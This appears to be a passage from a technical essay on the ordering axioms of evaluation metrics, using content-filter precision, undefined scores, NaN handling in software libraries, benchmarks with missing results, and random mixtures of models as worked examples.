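Precision is defined for A, B and C, so their scores decide every comparison between them, but it is undefined for D. Because D has no precision and its performance differs from A's, neither D ≲ A nor A ≲ D holds, so the two are incomparable. D is incomparable with B and C for the same reasons. It is still equivalent to itself and to any other filter that flags nothing on the same prompts.

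Two filters that never flag anything can still be incomparable if their test sets have different shares of harmful prompts. Suppose someone tests such a filter on 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful. Its performance is 0.2 on fn and 0.8 on tn, while D's is 0.1 and 0.9. Precision is undefined for both filters and their performances differ, so they are incomparable. This cannot happen if the share of harmful prompts is fixed, because all filters that flag nothing then have the same performance.

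Recall can be undefined for every system on a single test set. On the 900 harmless prompts, A raises 20 false alarms, B raises 5, C raises 90 and D raises none. These four performances differ, but recall is undefined for all of them because there are no harmful prompts to detect, so all six pairs are incomparable.

The time horizon is undefined for a model that solves every task and for a model that solves none, so the two are incomparable. The model that solves every task is also incomparable with a model whose horizon is ten minutes, even though the perfect model does at least as well on every task.

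### One block and isolated points

The induced ordering is a total preorder on the score's domain, so any two performances in the domain can be compared, with ties allowed. A performance outside the domain is comparable only with itself. Under precision, B ranks first, A second and C third, while D is outside the domain and cannot be compared with any of them.

In an ordering of this shape, comparability is transitive. If P₁ is comparable with P₂, and P₂ with P₃, then either all three are in the domain or all three are the same performance.

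Conflicting criteria produce a different pattern of incomparability. Under the rule of thumb that compares recall and the true negative rate together, A and B are incomparable because A has the higher recall and B has the higher true negative rate. A perfect filter is better than both, so comparability is not transitive. A developer could also make A better than B by raising A's true negative rate above B's. Under precision, no such improvement would make A better than D, because even the perfect filter, with a precision of 1, is incomparable with D.

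The difference shows up in the 29 preorders on three performances. A score that may be undefined for some of them can induce 23:

- the 13 total preorders
- nine in which one performance is isolated and the other two are comparable
- one in which all three are isolated

In each of the remaining six, two incomparable performances are either both better or both worse than a third, as A and B are both worse than the perfect filter.

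### Rewriting a formula can change the domain

Whether D is isolated can depend on which formula defines the score. For D, F1 is 0 when written as a single fraction but undefined when written as a harmonic mean.

The harmonic mean is also undefined for some filters whose precision and recall are both defined. Suppose filter G flags ten harmless prompts and nothing else. Its precision and recall are both zero, so computing the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall), would require dividing by zero.

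| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 as a fraction | F1 as a harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| D | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Under the fraction, D and G are equivalent, and both are worse than A. Under the harmonic mean, all three are incomparable. Rewriting the harmonic mean as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) still leaves D and G without a score, because the denominator is zero for G and undefined for D. Announcing a ranking by F1 therefore does not fully specify it unless every system has at least one true positive.

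Precision has the same problem. If π is the share of harmful prompts, r is recall and v is the true negative rate, precision equals πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − v)). On the 900 harmless prompts, A's recall is undefined, so this formula gives no value, even though the usual formula, true positives divided by all positive predictions, gives 0 / 20 = 0.

The choice of curve has a similar effect on the time horizon. METR compared several reasonable curves for Opus 4.6, and their 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. One alternative to the logistic curve averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. This average does not extend far beyond the longest task, so it gives no horizon if it stays above one half, while the logistic curve may still cross one half at a greater length. The average may also rise and fall as tasks get longer, so it can cross one half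 more than once.

Another alternative multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, because models occasionally fail even very easy tasks. This curve has a 50% horizon but no 99.9% horizon, because it never rises above 0.995. Under METR's usual curve, every model with a fitted h and a positive β has both horizons.

### The rank of a system with no score

The first axiom also sets bounds on the rank of a system with no score. With D included, the bounds under precision are:

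| Filter | Better | Better or equivalent | Lower bound | Upper bound | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | none | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | none | D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | A, B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | A, B | A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

D never flags anything, but it must share first place with B. B and D are incomparable, not tied. A is still second, since D is not better than A. Someone who sees only the ranks would probably conclude that D has better precision than A and C.

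The false impression can affect other calculations. Suppose an organiser averages each system's ranks on precision and accuracy, giving tied systems the best available rank. D is first on precision and third on accuracy, so its average is 2. C is third on both, so its average is 3. D therefore finishes ahead of C, even though D catches none of the 100 harmful prompts and C catches 90.

One can defend the axiom by saying that rank depends on how many systems are better, so D is first because no system is better than it. This count works well when criteria conflict. Under the rule of thumb, A, B, C and D share first place, and each offers a trade-off between recall and the true negative rate that none of the others improves on. Under precision, D is first only because its precision is undefined. If D flagged a single prompt, it would be first on its own with a precision of 1 if the prompt was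 harmful, or last with a precision of 0 if it was harmless.

Wider bounds would represent D more accurately. The upper bound could count every system that is not worse than the one being ranked, including incomparable systems. D could then have any rank from 1 to 4. But B could also have rank 1 or 2 and A rank 2 or 3, so an organiser could put both second even though A is worse than B. The existing bounds rule this out because they always give a worse system a larger rank.

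The axiom is therefore consistent, but a leaderboard should list D as unranked rather than print its rank as if it were a position. The axiom requires a rank for every system in the set, so the organiser has to leave D out of the set before ranking the others. The other filters, B, A and C, are still first, second and third, because D is neither better than nor equivalent to any of them.

The leaderboard should also give the reason a system is unranked. A reader learns much more about D from "Unranked: flagged nothing" than from a blank space. On a leaderboard of time horizons the reason is essential, because a model may be unranked for solving every task or for solving none, and under the axiom either model would be in first place. An organiser who instead gives D a precision of zero puts it in the block below C, but is then ranking by a different score.

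## Replacing undefined or missing scores by convention

Software often fills in D's precision automatically. When a classifier flags nothing, the precision function in scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library for Python, returns 0 with a warning by default. Its `zero_division` setting lets the user choose 0, 1 or NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined calculations such as 0/0.

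Each convention is also a rule for comparing filters, so it can be tested for reflexivity and transitivity. Under precision, A to D give these results:

| Convention | Reflexive | Transitive | Position of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| compare NaN directly with ≤ | no | yes | none |
| treat "neither is less" as a tie | yes | no | tied with A, B and C |
| sort NaN as the largest value | yes | yes | first |
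| use 0 | yes | yes | last |
| use 1 | yes | yes | first |
| put D last | yes | yes | last |
| drop D | yes, for the rest | yes | not listed |
| use the mean of the other precisions | yes | yes | third |
| use accuracy when a filter flags nothing | yes | yes | second |

Most of the conventions pass both tests, yet they put D in almost every possible position.

### Leaving the value as NaN

Nearly all computers follow IEEE 754, a standard for floating-point arithmetic. Under this standard, NaN is not less than, greater than or equal to any number, or even equal to itself. A program that checks whether X(P₁) ≤ X(P₂) therefore finds that D ≲ D is false when D's score is NaN, so its comparison is not reflexive. It is still transitive, because no ≤ comparison involving NaN is true. Adding the equality clause restores reflexivity, but the program has to compare the performances themselves, since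 comparing their scores would again test whether NaN equals NaN.

Many programs only check whether one value is less than another, and treat two values as tied if neither is less. D then ties with both B and C, although B is better than C. This rule is not transitive, because tied systems should compare the same way with every other system.

Sorting algorithms rely on transitivity to avoid comparing every pair. If Python's built-in sort receives the precisions of B, D and C in that order, it returns 0.923, NaN, 0.500, which is not ascending. It leaves the list unchanged because it compares only neighbouring values here, and neither NaN < 0.923 nor 0.500 < NaN is true. If the input order is B, C, D, it returns 0.500, 0.923, NaN. The order of B and C in the output therefore depends on D's position in the input.

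NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, avoids this problem by sorting NaN after every number. The result is a total preorder in which all undefined scores tie for highest. A leaderboard that lists the highest value first therefore ranks D first.

Piérard and colleagues' own Python library, Sorbetto (2025), is exposed to this problem. Its ranking class calculates the score of each system, sorts the results with NumPy and counts how many are larger than each one. It does not check for NaN. Another class calculates a system's rank under different weightings of the four outcomes, and it reverses the sign of the scores before sorting. Since minus NaN is still NaN, Sorbetto then puts an undefined score last. If D's precision is NaN, the two classes give different ranks, and neither set matches the ranks that the first axiom requires for the ordering induced by precision:

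| Filter | First axiom | Ranking class | Class for different weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Whether the ranking class ever receives NaN depends on the number type. Sorbetto calculates precision by ordinary division, without checking for zero. It stores the weights as plain Python numbers, and its documentation gives the same type for the probabilities of a single performance. Dividing 0 by 0 with plain Python numbers causes an error, so the program stops before it can print a wrong rank. With NumPy numbers, the same division returns NaN with a warning. A user-written score could also return NaN. The class for different weightings uses NumPy arrays, so D's precision becomes NaN there.

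Sorbetto is at version 0.1.0, and its developers warn that it is in an early phase and may change. Its core package has a separate relation for incomparable performances, but the ranking class does not use it to count ranks. Removing undefined scores before sorting would fix the positions of A, B and C.

Other libraries make the choice more visible. In pandas, a Python library for data tables, the ranking function gives NaN no rank by default, so B, A and C rank first, second and third, and D's rank is blank. The user can also choose to rank NaN at the top or the bottom. Hipparchus, a mathematics library for Java, has separate settings for NaN and ties.

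NaN can also be a useful warning to the organiser. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, so it is undefined unless the data contain both. In NannyML, a library for monitoring deployed models, code by Nuyttens returns NaN and a warning when a batch contains only one class.

### Zero, one or last place

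Giving D a fixed number creates a new score that is defined for every performance. This score therefore induces a total preorder whatever the number is, but D's position in it may not make sense.

If D's precision is set to 0, D ties with filter G, which also misses every harmful prompt but raises ten false alarms. If it is set to 1, D ties with a perfect filter and beats B, which catches 60 harmful prompts.

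Ranking undefined scores last has the same effect as setting them to −1. G then beats D, even though G makes every mistake that D makes and ten more. This convention also ties different performances that have no score. On the 900 harmless prompts, where recall is undefined for every filter, A would tie with D despite A's false alarms.

Ranking undefined scores last is even worse when a score can be undefined because a system did well. A model that solves every task has no time horizon, so this convention would rank it below a model with a horizon of three seconds. Likewise, a perfect filter's positive likelihood ratio is 1/0, so the filter would rank below A and B.

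Under IEEE 754, the perfect filter's ratio of 1/0 is infinity, which is larger than every finite number, so a program that follows the standard ranks that filter first. This is sensible because the ratio grows without limit as a filter approaches perfection. D has a recall of zero and flags no harmless prompts, so its ratio is 0/0, which is NaN.

### Dropping the system or estimating its score

If the organiser drops D, the other filters keep the same order. But averaging several scores and dropping only the undefined ones, as scikit-learn does when `zero_division` is NaN, can lower a filter's score when the filter improves. Suppose a filter has to identify violent and fraudulent prompts. It flags violent prompts with a precision of 0.9 and never flags fraudulent ones, so its average precision is 0.9. If the developer then teaches it to flag fraudulent prompts with a precision of 0.7, the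 average falls to 0.8, even though the filter now catches fraudulent prompts it used to miss.

The organiser could instead estimate D's precision as the mean of the other filters' precisions. The mean for A, B and C is 0.741, which puts D below A and above C. If C is withdrawn, the mean rises to 0.862 and D ranks above A, although neither filter's performance has changed. Each list is a total preorder, but under this convention adding or removing a system can change the order of the others.

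There is also no precision to estimate for D on these prompts, because it would still flag none of them if tested again.

### Why no value of precision fits D

We can't find a natural value for precision at D by looking at filters that are almost the same as D. This method works for many other undefined values. For example, x²/x is undefined at x = 0, but it is close to 0 whenever x is, so 0 is the natural choice.

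Suppose A handles a random 1% of the prompts and D the rest. This mixture flags one prompt in 1,000 on average. Its expected number of correct flags is 0.8, so its precision is 0.80. Reducing A's share to 0.01% makes correct flags and false alarms a hundred times rarer, but their ratio stays the same. In general, if A's share is λ > 0:

- true positives: 0.08λ
- false positives: 0.02λ
- precision: 0.08λ / (0.08λ + 0.02λ) = 0.80

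As λ approaches zero, the mixture's performance approaches D's, while its precision stays at 0.80. A continuous extension would therefore have to give D a precision of 0.80. But if B replaces A in the mixture, the precision is 0.923 for every positive share of B, so the extension would also have to give D a precision of 0.923, and no continuous extension can do both.

Filters arbitrarily close to D can have any precision from 0 to 1, so whatever precision the organiser assigns to D, some nearly identical filter's precision will differ from it by at least 0.5.

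Some analysts avoid undefined scores by adding one imaginary correct flag and one imaginary false alarm to every filter's counts. On the 1,000 prompts, this gives B 61/67, or 0.910, and A 81/102, or 0.794. C and D tie at exactly 0.5, although C catches 90 harmful prompts. For a test set of fixed size, the new score is defined everywhere and varies continuously. But it also changes the values for A and B, so it is not an extension of precision and doesn't contradict the argument above.

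### When class priors vary

If the share of harmful prompts can vary, many performances have an undefined precision, and they range from perfect to useless.

| Filter that flags nothing, tested on | Correct decisions | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| only harmless prompts | 100% | undefined |
| 10% harmful prompts | 90% | undefined |
| only harmful prompts | 0% | undefined |

A single replacement value c makes all three equivalent. With c = 0, the filter in the first row ranks below A, even though it makes no mistakes and A makes some. With c = 1, the filter in the last row ranks above A despite getting every prompt wrong.

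A value between 0 and 1 causes both problems. If c = 0.5, the flawless filter still ranks below A, whose precision is 0.80, and the filter that gets everything wrong ranks above G, whose precision is 0 although it classifies 890 of 1,000 prompts correctly. The constant must be at least 1 to avoid ranking a flawless performance below another, and at most 0 to avoid ranking a completely wrong performance above another, so no constant meets both requirements. These requirements follow from the second axiom of Piérard and colleagues, a condition on how a ranking treats good and bad outcomes.

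The replacement value could instead depend on the performance. A simple option is to use accuracy when a filter flags nothing and precision otherwise. The flawless filter then gets 1 and the filter that is always wrong gets 0, so the contradiction disappears. The rule also handles mixtures consistently. If a mixture flags anything, its precision lies between the lowest and highest precision of the filters in it that flag something. If it flags nothing, its accuracy is the weighted average of the accuracies of the filters in it.

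This extension therefore induces a total preorder and avoids the problem with constants. But it ranks the four filters as follows:

| Filter | Value used | Source of the value | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.923 | precision | 1 |
| D | 0.900 | accuracy | 2 |
| A | 0.800 | precision | 3 |
| C | 0.500 | precision | 4 |

D beats A only because nine in ten prompts are harmless. An operator who uses A could raise its score from 0.800 to 0.900 by switching the filter off, which would let through the 80 harmful prompts that A catches. The ordering is consistent, but it rewards filters for doing nothing whenever harmful prompts are rare. It also compares one filter's precision, which describes only the prompts it flags, with another's accuracy, which describes all prompts.

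### Systems that have not run every task

Benchmarks often combine many tasks, and some systems have results on only some of them. Unlike D's precision, these missing results usually have true values, which the organiser could find by running the systems, so estimating them can make sense.

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, list several reasons for missing scores, including the cost of running large benchmarks, private datasets and errors in data collection. They found that researchers usually discard the systems with missing scores or ignore some of the tasks, and argue that both can bias the results.

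Averaging only the available results can also mislead. Suppose model K scores 0.95 on an easy task and 0.50 on a hard one, while model L runs only the easy task and scores 0.90. L has the higher average, 0.90 against 0.725, although K beat it on the only task both ran.

Comparing two models only on the tasks they share avoids this problem, but the resulting comparisons may not be transitive. For example, if three tasks each have results for only two models, K can beat L on the first, L can beat M on the second, and M can beat K on the third, which forms a cycle.

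Himmi and colleagues use ranks instead. Their method has three steps:

1. For each task, list every complete ranking that keeps the order of the systems that ran it. If K beat L and M did not run the task, there are three such rankings, with M first, second or third.
2. For each pair of systems, calculate the share of these rankings in which one is above the other. M is above K in one of the three and above L in two.
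3. Add these shares over all tasks and opponents. The system with the smallest expected number of systems above it comes first. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting method based on ranks.

Listing all the rankings would take far too long even with little more than ten systems, because their number grows factorially. Himmi and colleagues derive formulas that compute the shares directly, with work that grows roughly as the cube of the number of systems. If neither system in a pair ran the task, each share is one half.

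The method can also use results on individual test questions, either by adding the shares over all questions at once or by ranking the systems on each task and then combining the rankings. Himmi and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the pairwise comparisons. To test the method, they collected more than 131 million scores, whereas earlier work on combining scores used about 250,000. They report that the method is more robust to missing results than existing methods.

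The method treats every possible position of a missing system as equally likely, so on average it places that system in the middle. This is generous to weak systems and harsh on strong ones. Suppose K beats L on three tasks, and M runs only the first task, where it comes last. The expected number of models above each one is:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
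| M | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| L | 1 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 13/3 |

M finishes ahead of L, although L beat it on the only task both ran. M gains by skipping the other two tasks. If K withdraws, the totals become 1 for L and 2 for M, so L moves ahead. The final list is transitive, but the order of L and M depends on whether K takes part. Such reversals are less likely when systems share many tasks. The assumption behind the method is hardest to defend when developers choose which results to publish, because they have a reason to leave out the bad ones.

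### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another approach estimates each benchmark's difficulty, so that a result on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same result on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, develops this approach. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies it to data that Epoch updates continuously. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the data cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

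The index uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that test designers developed to compare people who had answered different questions. In a standard form of the model, the expected result of model m on benchmark b is:

expected result = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the positive slope α_b determines how sharply results rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected result is 0.5. The fit estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the available results. Empty cells in the table contribute nothing to the fit, so they need no substitute scores.

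This example, in which both slopes are 1, shows how the method compares models with no benchmark in common. K scores 0.73 on an easy benchmark, and M scores 0.50 on a hard one. L runs both and scores 0.88 on the easy benchmark and 0.50 on the hard one. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, K's ability is about 1 and L's is about 2. Since L scores 0.50 on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is also about 2. M has the same score on it as L, so M's ability is about 2 as well. M therefore ranks above K despite its lower raw score.

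The results alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the expected results unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Fixing the scores of two models removes this freedom. As *Frontier Lag* explains, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Choosing other models or values would change the numbers but not the ranking, as long as the better of the two models still had the higher value.

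The comparison of K and M depends on L, the only link between the two benchmarks. Without L, raising M's ability and the hard benchmark's difficulty together by any amount would not change the fit, so the data would not determine whether M is better than K. A model with perfect results on every benchmark has no finite ability estimate unless the fitting procedure penalises extreme values, because a higher ability always fits its results better. Similarly, a longer time horizon always fits the results of a model that solves every task.

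New results can also change how old models compare. If another model does well on the hard benchmark and poorly on the easy one, the estimated gap in difficulty shrinks, and M may fall below K. The risk is smaller when two models have been tested on the same benchmarks. If one scores higher on every benchmark, its estimated ability is also higher, whatever difficulties and positive slopes the other models' results imply.

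## Conditions beyond reflexivity and transitivity

If we treat a higher error rate as better, the error rate still induces a preorder, but it ranks A last of the four filters and would rank a filter that got every prompt wrong above all four.

Reflexivity and transitivity cannot rule this out, since neither depends on what the outcomes mean. Piérard and colleagues therefore add two axioms, one relating the ordering to the task and the other relating it to what happens when someone combines systems at random.

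### Satisfaction and the second axiom

Satisfaction, S, measures how good each outcome is for the task. For the content filter, the natural choice is 1 for a correct decision (tp or tn) and 0 for a mistake (fp or fn). Accuracy is then the expected satisfaction. Whoever defines the task chooses these numbers, and Piérard and colleagues argue that a task is ill-defined without them.

Satisfaction can take more than two values. An evaluator of chatbots might assign 0 to a harmful answer, 0.5 to a refusal and 1 to a helpful answer.

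The second axiom concerns two performances P₁ and P₂ on the same outcome set. Suppose that for some level s:

- under P₁, the satisfaction is at most s with probability 1
- under P₂, the satisfaction is at least s with probability 1

Then P₁ must not be better than P₂. It may be worse, equivalent or incomparable.

For example, if one chatbot never gives a helpful answer and another never gives a harmful one, the axiom applies with s = 0.5, so the first chatbot cannot rank above the second. Scoring chatbots by the share of prompts they answer would violate the axiom, because a chatbot that answers every prompt harmfully would rank above one that always refuses.

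If the first chatbot gave even one helpful answer in a million, the axiom would no longer apply to this pair.

When satisfaction can only be 0 or 1, the axiom restricts very little. Piérard and colleagues point out in their work on precision and recall that it then requires only that no performance be worse than one with an accuracy of 0 or better than one with an accuracy of 1. The accuracies of A to D lie between 0.900 and 0.960, so the axiom allows them in any order. It also allows ties with the worst performances. For example, F1 gives 0 both to D, which is right nine times out of ten, and to a filter that is always wrong.

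### A sufficient condition for the second axiom

A score X satisfies the second axiom if, for every performance P in its domain, X(P) lies between the lowest and highest satisfaction of the outcomes that can occur under P. Formally, whenever P(E) = 1 for an event E, X(P) lies between the minimum and maximum of S on E.

To prove this, take P₁, P₂ and s as in the axiom. If either performance has no score, the two are identical and therefore equivalent, or they are incomparable. In both cases P₁ is not better. If both have a score:

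- every outcome that can occur under P₁ has a satisfaction of at most s, so X(P₁) ≤ s
- every outcome that can occur under P₂ has a satisfaction of at least s, so s ≤ X(P₂)

Together these give X(P₁) ≤ X(P₂), so P₁ ≲ P₂.

The error rate does not meet the condition. A filter that is always wrong produces only outcomes with a satisfaction of 0, so its score would have to be 0, but its error rate is 1. This does not prove that the error rate violates the axiom, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Twice the accuracy, for example, also fails the condition, since a perfect filter gets 2, but it gives the same ordering as accuracy. The error rate does violate the axiom, because it ranks the filter that is always wrong, which scores 1, above the perfect filter, which scores 0.

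Ranking filters by the share of prompts they flag has the same problem. On the 1,000 prompts, a perfect filter flags 100 and a filter that is always wrong flags 900.

### Mixtures and the third axiom

A score could satisfy the second axiom and still rank almost every system backwards. Suppose a score gives a perfect filter 1, a filter that is always wrong 0, and every other filter its own error rate. This score meets the sufficient condition, but it ranks A last of the four.

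The third axiom rules out the backward score by considering mixtures. A mixture chooses one of several systems at random each time it runs, with fixed probabilities. Piérard and colleagues call this choice "blind" because it does not depend on the input. If a coin toss chooses between A and a perfect filter, the mixture has an accuracy of 0.98, and the backward score gives it 0.02. A gets 0.04 and the perfect filter gets 1, so the mixture ranks below both. That makes little sense, because one of the two filters handles each prompt, and the coin toss does not depend on the prompt.

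Piérard and colleagues use a function Φ to state the axiom for other operations as well. For a set Π of performances known to be achievable, Φ(Π) contains every performance that is then certain to be achievable too. If mixing is the only operation, Φ(Π) is the set of weighted averages of the performances in Π. For A and B, it contains every performance λP_A + (1 − λ)P_B, with λ from 0 to 1.

Let P be a reference performance that is comparable with every member of Π, and let Q be any performance in Φ(Π). The axiom has four parts:

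1. If every member of Π is worse than or equivalent to P, so is Q.
2. If no member of Π is worse than or equivalent to P, neither is Q.
3. If P is worse than or equivalent to every member of Π, it is worse than or equivalent to Q.
4. If P is worse than or equivalent to no member of Π, it is not worse than or equivalent to Q.

If P is the best performance in Π, part 1 means that a mixture of the systems cannot perform better than P. If P is the worst, part 3 means that the mixture cannot perform worse than P. Parts 2 and 4 preserve strict comparisons, so a mixture of systems that all beat P also beats P.

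The axiom applies to a mixture only when the reference is comparable with every member of Π. Under precision, no performance is comparable with both A and D, so the axiom doesn't restrict mixtures of the two.

### A sufficient condition for the third axiom

The condition for a score has two parts:

- closure: if every performance in Π has a score, so does every performance in Φ(Π)
- betweenness: the score of every performance in Φ(Π) lies between the lowest and the highest score in Π

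Precision has both properties for mixtures. If two filters each flag something, a mixture of them does too, so the mixture's precision is defined. The even mixture of A and B has a precision of 84.8%, which is between their individual precisions of 80% and 92.3%.

Closure can fail even for simple formulas. Suppose a score divides by recall minus the false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts that a filter flags). One filter has a recall of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and another has a recall of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.3. Both filters have a score, but their even mixture has 0.2 for both rates, so its denominator is zero and it has no score. The mixture is then incomparable with the two filters, although part 1 requires it to be worse than or equivalent to the better one.

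For the proof, assume first that P and all members of Π lie in dom(X). By closure, Q does too, so X decides every comparison. Write m and M for the lowest and highest scores in Π. Betweenness gives m ≤ X(Q) ≤ M, and the four parts follow:

| Part | Assumption about every P′ in Π | In terms of m and M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X(P′) ≤ X(P) | M ≤ X(P) | X(Q) ≤ X(P) |
| 2 | X(P′) > X(P) | m > X(P) | X(Q) > X(P) |
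| 3 | X(P) ≤ X(P′) | X(P) ≤ m | X(P) ≤ X(Q) |
| 4 | X(P) > X(P′) | X(P) > M | X(P) > X(Q) |

In the table, Π is finite, so that m and M exist. This assumption loses no generality for mixtures, because each mixture combines finitely many systems.

### A missing case in the published proof

In their published proof, Piérard and colleagues infer from comparability that P and all members of Π have a score. This inference fails only when Π contains just P and P is outside the domain, because P is comparable with itself even though it has no score.

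Parts 1 and 3 then require every Q in Φ({P}) to be equivalent to P. Since P is outside the domain, it is equivalent only to itself, so Q must be the same performance as P. Mixtures always meet this condition, because choosing at random from a list of one system runs that system. The theorem therefore holds for mixtures, with one more line in the proof.

The theorem can fail for other operations. Suppose Φ allows noise that flips each of a filter's decisions with a fixed probability below one half. Suppose also that a filter scores 1 if its recall is higher than its false positive rate and 0 if not, and has no score if it flags nothing. Flipping decisions with probability q turns each rate r into q + (1 − 2q)r, so whichever rate was higher stays higher. A filter that flags something still does so after the noise. Closure and betweenness therefore hold. But D has no score, while D with 1% noise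 flags 1% of harmful and 1% of harmless prompts and scores 0. The two are incomparable, but the axiom requires them to be equivalent.

The theorem holds if we also require the operations to leave a performance unchanged when it has no score and is the only one in Π.

Noise raises a larger problem, which also affects systems that have a score. Every performance is comparable with itself, so parts 1 and 3 require any operation on a single system to produce an equivalent one. But 1% noise lowers A's accuracy from 0.960 to about 0.951, so accuracy violates the third axiom whenever Φ includes noise. Piérard and colleagues give noise as an example of an operation, but adding noise can make a system worse, so the requirement is too strict.

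They also suggest that allowing a classifier's outputs to be relabelled would lead to other suitable orderings. But one possible relabelling replaces every decision with "flag". This turns all filters tested on the same prompts into the same filter, so the axiom would make them all equivalent. The axiom works best for operations such as mixing, which leave a single system unchanged.

### Two scores that fail

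The geometric mean of recall and the true negative rate is the square root of their product. Researchers have used it since the 1990s as an alternative to the ordinary average of the two rates. D, which never flags anything, scores 0, and so does a filter that flags everything. If a coin toss chooses between them for each prompt, both rates are 0.5:

| System | Recall | True negative rate | Geometric mean |
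|---|---|---|---|
| never flags | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| always flags | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mixture is better than both of its components, which violates part 1 of the axiom, even though its decisions are completely random.

The problem also arises with useful filters. Suppose one filter has a recall of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.6, and another has a recall of 0.6 and a true negative rate of 0.9. Each has a geometric mean of about 0.735, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives 0.75 for both rates and a score of 0.75. A third filter with 0.74 for both rates would beat each of the first two but lose to their mixture.

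On a fixed test set, a mixture can score higher than its best component but cannot score lower than its worst. This is because the mixture's two rates are weighted averages of its components' rates, and the geometric mean of the averaged rates is never below the weighted average of the components' geometric means.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how strongly decisions and labels are correlated, fails in the other direction for filters that are better than chance. With equally many harmful and harmless prompts, it is:

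(TPR − FPR) / √((TPR + FPR)(2 − TPR − FPR))

TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall, and FPR is the false positive rate. Take a cautious filter that flags 20% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and an aggressive one that flags all the harmful prompts and 80% of the harmless ones:

| System | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Coefficient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
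| cautious | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 / √(0.2 × 1.8) | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| aggressive | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 / √(1.8 × 0.2) | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| even mixture | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 / √(1 × 1) | 0.200 | 0.6 |

All three have the same accuracy, but the mixture has a lower coefficient than both of its components, which violates part 3. The violation reverses if the two filters are worse than chance. For example, swapping TPR and FPR in the table changes the sign of every coefficient, so the mixture's −0.2 is higher than −0.333.

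Recall and the true negative rate each satisfy the third axiom, but their geometric mean doesn't. In their paper on tradeoffs, Piérard and colleagues took the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of seven pairs of scores and found that these means rarely satisfy the axioms, because the third one fails.

The 50% time horizon can fail too. In a toy suite of 15-minute and 4-hour tasks, suppose one model succeeds on 88.9% of the short tasks and 33.3% of the long ones, and another succeeds on 99.9% and 9.1%. The fitted curve gives each a horizon of two hours. Choosing between the two by coin toss for each task gives success rates of 94.4% and 21.2%, and a horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes.

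### When the mixture premise holds

These failures matter only if mixtures are a fair test of a score. The argument for the axiom assumes that a mixture's performance is the weighted average of its components' performances. This is true if each trial runs the system once, the random choice does not depend on the input, and nothing else about the trial changes. Testing a content filter on a fixed set of prompts meets all three requirements.

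Random classifiers also exist in practice. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) note in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* that training under constraints, such as fairness requirements, often produces such classifiers. An operator who sends a random half of the traffic to a new version of a filter is also running a mixture during the trial.

The premise can fail when one trial runs the system several times. Suppose model K always solves one half of a set of coding tasks and never the other, while model L does the reverse. The organiser allows two attempts per task and counts the task as solved if either succeeds. K and L both score 50%. If a coin toss chooses the model for each attempt, a task stays unsolved only when the coin picks the wrong model twice, so the mixture scores 75%. If the coin is tossed only once per task, the mixture scores 50% and the premise holds.

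Repeated runs can also make a mixture worse than both of its components. Suppose A catches 80 of the 100 harmful prompts, B catches 60, and 45 are caught by both. If users can resend a blocked prompt without limit, a coin toss between A and B will eventually let through every prompt that either filter misses. The mixture then stops only 45 prompts, fewer than B does alone. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) makes a similar point about random classifiers in general: one that is 99% accurate on each input will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts.

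Agents that work in many steps are an important example because each step is a separate run. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind a benchmark of real software problems, let a coding agent choose at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every step. On 50 tasks, the combination solved 39, while Sonnet 4 alone solved 33 and GPT-5 alone 32. A six-task difference could easily be chance, but a version that alternated between the two models also beat both, solving 333 of the full 500 tasks. None of the other four combinations beat its best component. GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini solved 31, one fewer than either model alone.

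*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu et al., 2024) found a similar effect in conversation. One of three small chat models, chosen at random, wrote each reply, and the study compared this blend with each model on separate groups of users over 30 days. Users spent more time with the blend than with any of its components. Each model's input includes the replies that the others wrote earlier in the conversation, so the blend can produce conversations that no single model would.

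Neither result contradicts the third axiom, because Φ contains only performances that are certain to be achievable given those already known, and nobody could have calculated 39 out of 50 from the separate results. But the results do show that whether a random combination of AI systems can beat the best system depends on how often the system runs in each trial.

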